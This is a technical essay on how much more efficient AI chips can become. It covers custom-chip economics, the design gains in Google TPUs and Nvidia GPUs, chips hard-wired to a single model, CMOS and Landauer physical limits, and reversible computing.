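The argument depends on how much a company spends on computing. A custom chip with a multiplier of M saves a fraction 1 − 1/M of that spending, so it pays for itself if:

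S > F / (1 − 1/M)

S is what the company would otherwise spend over the chip's life, and F is the cost of developing the chip. Krishna and colleagues put F at well over $400 million for a leading-edge chip. With M at 1.5, the company would save money only if S were more than $1.2 billion. If agents cut F to $50 million (an invented figure), that threshold would fall to $150 million, and many more companies could afford a chip of their own.

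Agents can't remove all of that cost, because a single tape-out can cost tens of millions of dollars however little the design work costs. The workload must also last long enough for the chip to repay its cost, and a chip can take about two years to go from tape-out to full production. Redwood's 48-hour updates are useful only before tape-out, because the circuits are fixed afterwards. Specialisation can also remove only so much waste, so a company couldn't expect the same saving from each new chip.

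The founders also hope for a feedback loop between AI and chips. Architect Labs reports an early version, in which a Qwen model running on Redwood helped design the next Redwood. But the model would have been about as useful running on an Nvidia chip. The loop would speed up only if the new hardware let designers run more or better AI than before.

Ricursive Intelligence's main public result so far is a language model. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says that a private version of the model powers the company's chip-design platform, but it doesn't report any chip designed that way. The company trained the model for $32 million and says its recipe matches the open model Olmo 3 on code with up to 16 times less training compute. That comparison needs the same scrutiny as Redwood's, because Ricursive's training data contained much more code than Olmo 3's. The company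 also fitted the model's structure to Nvidia's existing chips, which is the reverse of designing a chip around a model.

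## What design contributed to a decade of Google and Nvidia AI chips

Human engineers have improved AI chips far more than any AI design tool has so far. Google's training chips do about 29 times as much arithmetic per watt as those from eight years earlier, and Nvidia credits design with a several-hundred-fold improvement since 2012. But the largest of these gains came from removing waste that is now mostly gone. On the same manufacturing process, better design could probably make AI chips another 2 to 10 times as efficient.

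### Google's TPUs from 2017 to 2025

Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, compare five generations of TPUs built for training.

| Measure | TPU v2 (2017) | Ironwood (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic per TPU, trillion operations a second | 46 (16-bit) | 4,614 (8-bit) | 100 |
| The same, 16-bit only | 46 | 2,307 | 50 |
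| Memory per TPU | 16 GiB | 192 GiB | 12 |
| Memory bandwidth per TPU | 700 GB/s | 7,300 GB/s | 10 |
| Peak arithmetic per watt | 1 (baseline) | 29 | 29 |
| TPUs per supercomputer | 256 | 9,216 | 36 |

Part of the hundredfold gain came from using more silicon and more power. Ironwood has two compute dies in one package. The rated power of a whole supercomputer rose 123-fold while the number of TPUs rose 36-fold, so rated power per TPU rose about 3.4-fold. Dividing 100 by 3.4 gives the 29-fold gain per watt.

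A factor of 2 in that 29 comes from counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones. The remaining factor of 14.7 is equivalent to growth of 40 percent a year, the same as the general trend for leading AI chips.

Better manufacturing explains some of the 14.7. Google made TPU v2 on a 16-nanometre process. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM on how much AI chips owe to their process, gives standard estimates in which a circuit needs a third as much power at 5 or 3 nanometres as at 16. If Ironwood uses either process, manufacturing accounts for a factor of 3, and a factor of 4.9 is left:

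29 ≈ 2 (number format) × 3 (process) × 4.9 (everything else)

"Everything else" comes to about 22 percent a year and is mostly design, though it also includes newer memory, packaging and power delivery. The estimate is rough, partly because the table in *Defying Moore* shows no power saving between 5 and 3 nanometres. If that step saved a quarter of the power, the factor left for design would be 3.7. AlphaChip's contribution, a factor of at most 1.07, is part of this remainder.

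Google made these gains while keeping the same basic design. Jouppi and colleagues show that a block diagram of TPU v2 still describes Ironwood, although later generations have larger matrix units, wider instructions and more memory.

Peak figures also overstate the gain in real use. From TPU v5p to Ironwood, peak arithmetic per watt rose 5.6-fold, but Google's estimate of carbon emissions from electricity per operation actually used fell only 3.7-fold, which implies an equal rise in useful work per watt. Memory is one likely reason, since its bandwidth has grown tenfold while peak arithmetic has grown a hundredfold.

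### Nvidia's factor of 5,000

Nvidia's best chip of 2012 did about 4 trillion operations a second, and its B200 of 2024 does 20,000 trillion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, explained the sources of this gain in a talk for the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The factor for complex instructions comes from his earlier slides, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of gain | Factor |
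|---|---|
| Number formats, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 |
| Process technology, from 28 nanometres to 4 | 3 |
| Sparsity | 2 |
| Two dies instead of one | 2 |
| Product | 4,800 |

The gains from number formats, complex instructions and sparsity multiply to a factor of 800, compared with a factor of 3 from process technology. Complex instructions alone produced a gain four times as large as that from process technology.

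Shorter numbers save so much energy because a chip multiplies by combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the length. Halving the length cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter and the energy of moving a number to half.

Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more work. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, Dally (2023) puts the energy needed to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its data at 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on an old 45-nanometre process. The multiplication and addition themselves took only 1.5 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two small matrices, doing 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same 30 picojoules of overhead. This cut the total energy per operation from almost 16 picojoules to 1.1.

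Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Developers set two of every four weights (the numbers a model learns) to zero, then retrain the model so that the others compensate. The chip then does half the multiplications, but only for models prepared this way.

These factors are chief scientist Dally's attributions. Without the second die, they multiply to 2,400, but he puts the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250. Giving each die more power probably accounts for the difference, which is nearly a factor of 2.

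The intermediate years fit less well. By 2018 Nvidia had 8-bit arithmetic and matrix instructions, which by these factors should have made its chips about 200 times as fast, but the actual gain was 66-fold. Nvidia evidently needed several more generations to get the full benefit, by filling its chips with matrix units.

Nvidia designed its 2012 chip for graphics and scientific computing, so much of the factor of 800 is the one-time gain from turning a graphics chip into an AI chip. TPU v2 already used short numbers and matrix units, so Google's factor of about 4 or 5 is a better guide to what design adds once a chip is specialised.

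### Savings that engineers can't repeat

Instruction overhead on Nvidia's current GPUs is down to about 11 percent of the energy spent on arithmetic, according to Dally's 2026 talk. Eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of at most 1.11. Engineers have already achieved almost all of a saving that could once have improved efficiency by a factor of 12.5.

Data movement offers more room for improvement, but the possible gains are limited there too. In an experimental accelerator that Nvidia built for research, arithmetic used 47 percent of the energy, and the rest went to moving numbers and to reading and writing small memories. Even if those other operations used no energy, the accelerator would be only 2.1 times as efficient. Gains from using chip area better are limited in the same way, because at most all of a chip's transistors can do useful arithmetic.

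Number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 4, and only two halvings remain before they reach a single bit. The Next Platform once reported that Dally didn't expect formats to go much below 4 bits, because accuracy suffers. By 2026 he expected to go "quite a bit less than four bits", and pointed out that clever coding can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. He still thought the next steps would be harder than the early ones.

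In Nvidia's 4-bit format, each group of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes an average of 4.5 bits. The software also cuts off extreme values, which leaves more of the 16 values that 4 bits can represent for the range where most weights lie. Dally says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6.

Shorter numbers could still save energy. As a rough estimate, if arithmetic takes 47 percent of the energy and shrinks with the square of the number's length, while the rest shrinks in proportion to the length, going from 4 bits to 3 would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.5, and going from 4 bits to 2 would improve it by a factor of 2.6. Real savings would be smaller, because the chip has to add up the products at higher precision, and a 2-bit number can take only four values.

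The first chip from the Toronto-based start-up Taalas stored most of a model's weights in 3 bits each and some in 6, and Taalas acknowledges that the model's answers got worse. Its second generation uses 4 bits.

Dally reports that an Nvidia research chip did 95.6 trillion operations per joule on a 5-nanometre process, against 9 trillion for the H100. This gap may overstate the room for improvement. The research chip used 4-bit numbers and the H100 figure is for 8-bit ones, which could explain up to a factor of 4. The research chip also reached its best efficiency at 0.46 volts, the bottom of its range. Low voltage raises FLOP/J but lowers FLOP/$, because chips run slowly at low voltage and an operator would need much more silicon for the same output.

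### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argued that specialised chips owe most of their progress to better transistors and would stall when transistors stopped improving. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model how much a chip should gain from its size, process, clock speed and power limit. Then they divided each chip's reported gain by this physical gain:

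specialisation return = reported gain / physical gain

A return of 1 means the designers got no more out of their transistors than earlier designers did. The table's last column gives the efficiency gains that Fuchs and Wentzlaff thought were still to come. They assumed that 5 nanometres would be the final process, so these gains include some progress in manufacturing.

| Application | Performance gain so far | Specialisation return | Projected further efficiency gain |
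|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding chips | 64 | below 1 for the fastest chips | 1.2 to 14 |
| Graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Bitcoin mining chips | about 600 per unit of area | about 2 | 1.4 to 5 |
| Neural networks on FPGAs | up to 24 | up to 6 | 2.7 to 3.5 |

Bitcoin mining is the clearest case because the calculation never changes. Moving from ordinary processors to custom chips brought an enormous one-time gain. After that, designers found few new ways to arrange the calculation, and nearly all further progress came from smaller transistors. Design contributed more for neural networks because researchers were still inventing new ways to run them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff had only four years of data on neural networks and expected the returns from design to level off as the field matured.

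Chips made since then have partly contradicted this forecast. Jouppi and colleagues write that TPUs have "hurdled the Accelerator Wall", and process technology does account for only a factor of 3 in Google's 29-fold gain per watt. Their claim is weaker for raw speed, because *The Accelerator Wall* counts extra transistors as a physical gain. By the estimates in *Defying Moore*, a die made at 5 or 3 nanometres holds 5 to 8 times as many transistors as one of the same size at 16. Ironwood has two dies, so it would have 10 to 17 times as many transistors as TPU v2. Its 16-bit arithmetic is 50 times as fast, which leaves a factor of 3 to 5 for faster clocks and better design.

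Nvidia's recent record is closer to what Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted. Its chips have become 77 times as fast since 2018, but the techniques it has added in that time account for a factor of only about 4. Using 4-bit numbers gave a factor of 2, sparsity gave another 2, and lower instruction overhead added a few percent. The remaining factor of 18 came from a second die, newer processes, more power and more matrix units.

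*Defying Moore* makes the opposite case with a simulated AI chip called Galileo, designed for an old 12-nanometre process. In the simulations, Galileo ran AI models 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100, with 7 times the energy efficiency. A larger version was 1.4 times as fast as the 5-nanometre H100, with 3.8 times the energy efficiency. According to the article, moving a chip from 12 nanometres to 3 would make language models run at most 2.9 times as fast, because a better process does not speed up work that is waiting for memory.

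Nobody has built Galileo, and its efficiency figures look generous. The article lists both the larger version and the H100 at 350 watts, so if both drew their rated power, being 1.4 times as fast would make Galileo only 1.4 times as efficient. The figure of 3.8 depends on modelled energy use. The speed result is more believable because Galileo achieves it by keeping its arithmetic units busy, which GPUs often fail to do.

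### Chips hard-wired for one model

Taalas has taken specialisation about as far as it can go. Its HC1 chip runs a single language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are built into the circuits. An ordinary chip has to fetch those weights from memory repeatedly. *From LLM to Silicon* (2026), which proposes a similar design, estimates that reading a bit from separate memory chips takes about 20 picojoules, compared with 0.5 picojoules from permanent memory on the chip.

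Taalas makes HC1 on TSMC's 6-nanometre process, a generation or more behind the one Nvidia uses. The chip produces about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. *From LLM to Silicon* lists its power as 250 watts, which works out to 68 tokens per joule. The figure for Nvidia's H200 in the same table is 0.33, about 1/200 of that.

That comparison is unfair to the H200, which normally serves many users at once. A commenter in *The path to ubiquitous AI (17k tokens/sec)*, an online discussion of HC1, cites an Nvidia test in which an H200 produced 12,000 tokens a second in total on a somewhat larger model. At 700 watts, that is 17 tokens per joule. HC1's advantage then falls to a factor of 4, or about 2.5 after adjusting for model size. This estimate is rough, relies on a weak source, and assumes that 17,000 tokens a second is HC1's total output. It also doesn't adjust for HC1's older manufacturing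 process, which lowers its efficiency, or its use of numbers with fewer bits, which raises it.

Larger models are harder to hard-wire because they don't fit on one chip. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, calculate that hard-wiring GPT-OSS 120B in the simplest way would take more than $6 billion worth of photomasks, because each chip would have a different pattern. They propose storing the weights in the upper layers of wiring instead, so that all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks.

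Their method also removes most of the multiplications. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 values, so the wires carry all the inputs that need the same weight to one place, where the circuit adds them up and multiplies the total by that weight once. One artificial neuron then needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880.

In simulations of the finished layout, this design produced 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times as many as an H100. But the H100 there produced only 45 tokens a second, far fewer than a busy GPU can produce. In OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño, Nvidia's newer GB200 processed about 45 tokens per joule on the same model. If eight-ninths of those were input tokens, which take less energy to process, the GB200 generated about 5 output tokens per joule, and the hard-wired design's advantage over it would be closer to sevenfold.

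Liu and colleagues reach a similar figure for cost. They estimate that the hard-wired system would do 8.6 times as much work per dollar as H100s over three years, if its owner replaced the weights annually. The first version would cost $184 million to develop and each update $44 million.

Hard-wiring a chip removes most of its flexibility. According to CNX Software's article on HC1 (2026), users can change how much text HC1 processes at once and add small adjustments to the model, but they can't replace the model. Such a chip also couldn't do ordinary training, which changes the weights at every step.

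The model also ages while the chip is in production. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, notes that Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, 19 months before Taalas announced HC1. If algorithms improve threefold a year, by then a new model could do the same work with almost six times less computation, which would more than cancel an efficiency gain of 2.5 to 4. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) says Taalas can turn a model into silicon in two months. At that speed, a chip used for one year would run a model that was eight months old on average, which would reduce the penalty to a factor of about 2.

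In August 2026, AMD agreed to buy Taalas. It plans to combine Taalas's technology with its own GPUs, which could run whatever the hard-wired chips can't (AMD, 2026).

These chips are consistent with *The Accelerator Wall*. Building a model's weights into the chip creates a new kind of platform, as the first custom Bitcoin chips did. This brings a large one-time gain, after which the designer has little left to specialise.

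### What design could still add

The table gives rough estimates of how much more efficient an AI chip could become on today's manufacturing process while still running many different models. The ceilings come from the figures above, but the lower values are judgements.

| Source of gain | Cautious | Generous |
|---|---|---|
| Less instruction overhead | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Less data movement (a quarter or a half of its energy) | 1.15 | 1.36 |
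| Shorter numbers (3 bits or 2) | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| More sparsity | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Less time waiting for data | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Product | 2.0 | 12 |

The generous total is probably too high because the gains overlap. Shorter number formats, for example, leave less data movement to eliminate. Dally forecast in 2024 that sparsity, number formats and data movement would together bring another factor of 10. He knows Nvidia's plans but also has a reason to be optimistic about them. Jalapeño's peak efficiency is at most 1.26 times that of Nvidia's Rubin, which uses the same process, and this suggests that the quick gains are smaller.

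A range of 2 to 10 therefore seems reasonable, with the most likely values around 4 or 5. At the usual pace of progress in energy efficiency, a factor of 2 takes two years and a factor of 10 takes 6.6. Training may have more room to improve than running finished models, because much of it still uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Hard-wiring a single fixed model into a chip could exceed the top of the range, but it saves some of the same energy as the other improvements, so its gain wouldn't fully multiply with theirs.

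Human engineers would find many of these design gains without AI, but slowly, since Dally estimates that designing a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years. AI tools could deliver the gains sooner, but they wouldn't add to the limited total available.

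## Two estimates of the physical limits on chip efficiency

Better design could make AI chips perhaps 2 to 10 times as efficient on today's manufacturing process, but the physical limits are much higher. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips made with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all of today's processors, could become about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts the limit for any computer that erases information at about three million times the efficiency of today's chips. Layout tools like AlphaChip can deliver very little of either gain, because most of the 200-fold gain depends on better transistors and lower voltages, and the three-million-fold estimate leaves out overheads that every real chip has.

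### The least energy a CMOS chip could use

Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy that a CMOS chip could spend on one operation with 4-bit numbers. They count two costs, switching the transistors and charging the wires between them:

E = (Q × N_T) + (C_L × L × N × V²)

The maximum efficiency is 1/E. The table gives the range they consider possible for each quantity in a chip at the limit.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
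|---|---|---|
| Q | Heat released when one transistor switches | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules |
| N_T | Transistors that switch per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| C_L | Capacitance per metre of wire | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 farads |
| L | Average length of a wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| N | Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 |
| V | Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The range for Q starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must release when it erases one bit. The limit equals *k* × T × ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10^-21, which omits the ln 2, but this doesn't affect their range. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would constantly lose it to random thermal motion. Ho and colleagues think reliable storage takes 10 to 100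 times as much energy.

The estimate of N_T starts from a published 4-bit multiplier that needs about 300 transistors. Only about a tenth of a circuit's transistors switch in a typical clock cycle, so the minimum is 30. The maximum allows for ten times as much circuitry, all of it switching. Each switching transistor charges at least one wire, so N has the same range.

Wire length depends on transistor size. Ho and colleagues infer that the H100 charges about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor that switches, which is five times the spacing between transistor gates. They assume this ratio will hold as transistors shrink. An industry roadmap projects that the spacing will reach 38 nanometres by 2037, so the upper value for wire length is 190 nanometres. The lower value is for transistors 2.5 nanometres wide, with gates about as wide as one repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

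The capacitance of a metre of wire has barely changed since 2007. Better insulation could lower it about fourfold at most, but the range allows for a tenfold reduction. Voltage could fall further, since transistors can in theory switch at 0.036 volts. However, circuits run slowly at low voltage, so they leak energy for longer while they work. One study found that a multiplier used the least energy at about 0.2 volts, compared with roughly 0.7 volts in current chips.

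With every parameter in the middle of its range (on a logarithmic scale), the transistors use 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per operation and the wires use 5.5 × 10^-17, so the chip would do 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues' figure is half that, 4.7 × 10^15. They repeatedly drew random values for the parameters, treating a value between 30 and 300 as being as likely as one between 300 and 3,000, and took the geometric mean of the results. In most draws, one of the two energy uses was much larger than the other and largely determined the total. They also correlated the parameters to a random degree, because engineers may have to trade one against another. This widened the spread of the results.

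The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction, so in this model the limit has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 9 × 10^14 and 2.4 × 10^16. With every parameter at its least favourable value, the limit would be 2.3 × 10^13. Existing hardware already rules this out, because the experimental Nvidia chip that Dally described reached four times that figure.

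### The room left above the chips of 2026

The H100 does about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. To compare it with a 4-bit limit, Ho and colleagues assume that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. The limit of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule at 4 bits is then equivalent to 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, which is 207 times the H100's rate. Without this conversion, the gap would appear to be more than 3,000-fold.

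The table also makes this comparison for Rubin, Nvidia's 2026 chip. According to Nvidia's data sheet, Rubin does 35 quadrillion operations a second at 4-bit precision, 17.5 quadrillion at 8-bit or 4 quadrillion at 16-bit. For power, the table uses the 1,800 watts per chip that Nvidia assumes in its performance charts.

| Number format | Rubin, operations per joule | CMOS limit | Remaining factor |
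|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 132 |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 121 |
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 4.7 × 10^15 | 242 |

The 4-bit comparison is the most reliable because it needs no conversion. OpenAI's Jalapeño, at about 19 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, gives almost the same result. Nvidia's headline figure for Rubin, 50 quadrillion operations a second, counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Using that figure would shrink the remaining factor to about 170.

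Rubin has more room left at 4 bits than the H100 had at 16 because going from 16 bits to 4 raises the theoretical limit 16-fold but makes Rubin only 8.75 times as fast. The speedup is probably smaller partly because the energy for moving a number falls only in proportion to its length. If so, the 16-bit and 8-bit limits in the table are too low, and the true factors for those formats are larger.

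Chip efficiency at 16 bits has improved slowly. In 2024, Epoch AI listed a Meta chip at 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule, almost as many as Rubin performs.

A complete data centre is further from the limit than its chips are. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips can do 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations a second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. The limit is 336 times higher. Nvidia's experimental low-voltage chip is within a factor of 49 of the limit.

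### How much of the room design can reach

The H100 figures in Ho and colleagues' paper show where the improvement would have to come from. The table compares today's values for the wires with the middle of each range.

| Quantity | H100 | Middle of range | Gain | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wire length, L | 240 nm | 49 nm | 4.9 | Process technology and layout |
| Wires per operation, N | about 925 | 300 | 3.1 | Architecture |
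| Capacitance per metre, C_L | 2 × 10^-10 F | 6.3 × 10^-11 F | 3.2 | Process technology |
| Voltage squared, V² | 1 | 0.06 | 17 | Process technology and design |

These gains multiply to about 800, roughly four times the overall gain of 207. Transistor energy becomes about half the total at the limit, which reduces the overall gain by a factor of 2, and the random sampling reduces it by another factor of 2. The split between wire length and voltage is uncertain. Ho and colleagues assumed 1 volt when they inferred the wire length of 240 nanometres. At 0.7 volts, the wires would be twice as long, and a factor of 2 would move from voltage to wire length.

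Layout affects only L, and the fall from 240 to 49 nanometres in the table comes entirely from smaller transistors. A better layout would lower the ratio of wire length to gate spacing below five. Even if AlphaChip's 6.2 percent reduction applied to every wire and wires used all of the chip's energy, the H100 would move from 207 to 194 times below the limit. If a future layout tool halved the length of every wire, the H100 would still be more than 100 times below the limit.

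Architects can do more, because they decide how much circuitry works on each operation. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Ho and colleagues guess that at least a third of these serve 16-bit arithmetic, while a bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800. That implies roughly tenfold overhead in the arithmetic circuitry. If designers removed all of it, and energy fell in proportion, the H100's efficiency would still be 21 times below the limit.

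They would probably save less than a factor of 10, because Ho and colleagues counted transistors, not energy, and many of the extra transistors may sit idle during a calculation. In Nvidia's experimental accelerator, eliminating all the energy not spent on arithmetic would only about double efficiency. Shorter numbers account for a large part of the 2-to-10-fold gain still available to designers, but they don't help here because the limit is already for 4-bit operations.

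Q and C_L depend mainly on materials and transistor structure, which the factory determines. Voltage depends on both the factory and the chip's designers. Designers can already lower it by accepting a slower chip, but going much lower requires transistors that leak less and switch on more sharply.

Process engineers are still making large gains in energy efficiency. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that a new IBM process improved efficiency by up to 70 percent over IBM's 2-nanometre chip of 2021. IBM expects the process to reach the market within about five years. A 1.7-fold gain equals about eight successive gains of 1.066, the upper bound for AlphaChip.

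### What the CMOS limit leaves out

Ho and colleagues' estimate applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and discard the energy in each wire when it switches. It therefore excludes analogue chips, which compute with continuous voltages, as well as optical connections, computing inside memory and most reversible computing. It arguably also excludes Taalas's hard-wired chips, because they store a model's weights among the circuits that use them.

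A more serious omission for AI chips is the energy for reading separate memory. Ho and colleagues based L on the short wires inside an arithmetic unit, but they also give a current figure of about 5 picojoules for each bit read from a memory chip. Fetching a 4-bit number therefore takes about 20 picojoules, as much energy as about 94,000 operations at the CMOS limit. A chip at the limit would have to do that many operations with each number it fetched to keep memory to half of the total energy use. Unless memory improves too, AI chips will stop getting more efficient long before they reach a 200-fold gain.

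They also ignore leakage, which they expect to be small unless voltages fall very low. That is reasonable for the middle of their range, but less so for the most optimistic values, where leakage and switching would use similar amounts of energy.

### Forethought's three million

Forethought's estimate uses the Landauer limit alone and doesn't depend on what the computer is made of. At room temperature, a joule is enough for about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one loses 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten to allow for intermediate steps:

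(3 × 10^20 erasures per joule) / (10 erasures per operation) = 3 × 10^19 operations per joule

Forethought puts today's efficiency at about 10^13, which is a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, below the limit. Rubin's 8-bit figure is 9.7 × 10^12, so the starting point is about right for 2026. Forethought calls the calculation a rough research note, and three of its simplifications make the limit look easier to approach than it is.

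Real transistors need much more energy than the Landauer limit to work reliably. In a simple model, a bit held with *x* times that energy has a 2^-*x* chance of flipping by accident. At ten times the minimum, about one switch in a thousand would fail. If a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each clock cycle, the chip makes about 1.5 × 10^19 switches a second. At 64 times the minimum, it would make about one error a second, and at 100 times, less than one every 2,000 years. A large chip therefore needs an energy per switch near the top of Ho and colleagues' 10-to-100-fold range, unless it uses energy to correct errors instead.

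Forethought also leaves out wires. If all of Ho and colleagues' wire parameters took their most favourable values, the wires alone would limit a chip to about 3.3 × 10^18 8-bit operations per joule, a ninth of Forethought's figure. (Ho and colleagues' summary table gives a value ten times lower, which doesn't match the paper's own parameter ranges.) With mid-range values, the limit would be 4.5 × 10^15.

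The count of ten erasures is the least certain part of the estimate. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier uses 64 AND gates before it adds anything, and each new calculation overwrites their outputs. A realistic count for conventional circuits is therefore closer to 100.

But the number of bits erased per operation could also be much lower than ten. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices of 8-bit numbers takes two billion operations. If the result has the same format, the computer starts with 16 million bits and ends with 8 million, so by Forethought's reasoning it has to erase only 8 million, or 0.004 bits per operation. To get near that figure, the computer would have to avoid erasing intermediate results.

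| Assumption | 8-bit operations per joule | Factor above Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures | 3 × 10^19 | 3,100,000 |
| 10 times the energy, for reliability | 3 × 10^18 | 310,000 |
| 100 times the energy | 3 × 10^17 | 31,000 |
| 100 times the energy and 100 erasures | 3 × 10^16 | 3,100 |
| Wires only, middle of CMOS ranges | 4.5 × 10^15 | 460 |
| Full CMOS estimate | 1.2 × 10^15 | 121 |

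The two estimates are therefore compatible. Forethought's is an upper limit on the efficiency of computers that erase information, and the need for reliability and wires accounts for most of the gap between that limit and the CMOS limit.

Cooling the computer doesn't get around the ceiling. The Landauer limit falls in proportion to temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that switches using about five times the Landauer limit for −269°C. Counting the energy for perfect refrigeration, it would still use about five times the room-temperature limit, and real refrigerators are considerably less efficient. The device shows that a single memory bit can come close to the limit, although it does no computing.

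### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing could in principle beat both estimates, because the Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run every step backwards. It copies its answer and then reverses the calculation, which returns its working memory to the starting state without erasing information.

A chip also has to recover the energy in its wires and transistors. An ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the power supply and loses ½ × C × V² as heat however slowly the rest of the chip runs. In adiabatic switching, the supply voltage rises gradually and the wire's voltage follows it. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the loss as:

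E = (R × C / T) × C × V²

R is the resistance of the path and T is the time the voltage takes to rise. Doubling T halves the loss. When the voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply, which can use it for the next step. Leakage eventually outweighs the benefit of going slower, so each circuit has a speed at which it loses the least energy.

Thornton explains why such a chip should also avoid erasing information, even though CMOS switching uses about a million times the Landauer limit. Charge can flow back to the supply only along a path that the circuit's stored values keep open. If a gate has erased those values, it dissipates the full switching energy as heat. Reversible logic could therefore save energy long before chips approach the Landauer limit.

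Saving energy this way requires running the chip more slowly. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the London start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. This must mean energy per second, because by Thornton's formula each operation takes half the energy, and the chip does half as many operations per second. Two chips at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed, using half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this suits AI, which can divide its work among many processors.

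The second chip usually costs more than the electricity it saves. Ho and colleagues put an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and its electricity at about $3,000 over five years. Replacing it with two half-speed chips at $30,000 each would save $1,500 in electricity and add $30,000 in hardware. Reversible chips would make sense only if chips became far cheaper or power much scarcer. Most reversible designs also need about twice as many transistors, because they send each signal along with its opposite.

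Reversing a calculation also takes memory and extra steps. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) works out when erasing old states would use less energy. Suppose a computer has room for four saved states, and erasing one uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step. If it erases every old state, each step of the calculation uses 9 units of energy, one for the step and eight for the erasure. The best schedule is to advance four steps using nine reversible moves and then erase one state, which uses 17 units, or 4.25 per step. With enough memory to avoid erasing, the computer would use about 2 units per step. Reversible steps that use an eighth of the energy of erasure therefore improve efficiency by a factor of between 2 and 4.5 in this example, depending on memory.

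### What reversible chips have achieved

Vaire's test chip, Ice River, is the most advanced demonstration so far. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in August 2025 the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Michael Frank, a scientist at Vaire, says it is the first to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip.

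Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Ice River runs at 500 MHz and uses a 22-nanometre process. A conventional circuit would have lost 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much as a simple bank of capacitors. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, in line with Vaire's statement to Kahn (2025) in May that its technology could halve the electricity many computations need. The adder's factor of 1.41 equals about one year of ordinary progress in energy efficiency.

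Earley told eeNews Europe that the logic on Vaire's first chip was deliberately simple and unoptimised because the company had put most of its effort into the power supply. The second chip is meant to compete on speed, power and area. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as proof of concept. Vaire nevertheless says it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years, and *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2021) called the approach the only future for general digital computing.

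DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic test chips, none of which led to a commercial product. He blames the inductors, the coils that store the recycled energy between steps, because ordinary metal ones lose too much of it. He calculates that on-chip inductors would limit the efficiency gain of a 100-watt chip running at 1 GHz to a factor of 6 or 13, depending on the inductors' shape, even if nothing else lost any energy.

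Superconducting inductors would lose much less energy, but they need extreme cold. DeBenedictis estimates that a chip like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers of them, while the control chips in quantum computers, which are already cold, would need only one or two. He expects reversible logic to become useful in those control chips first.

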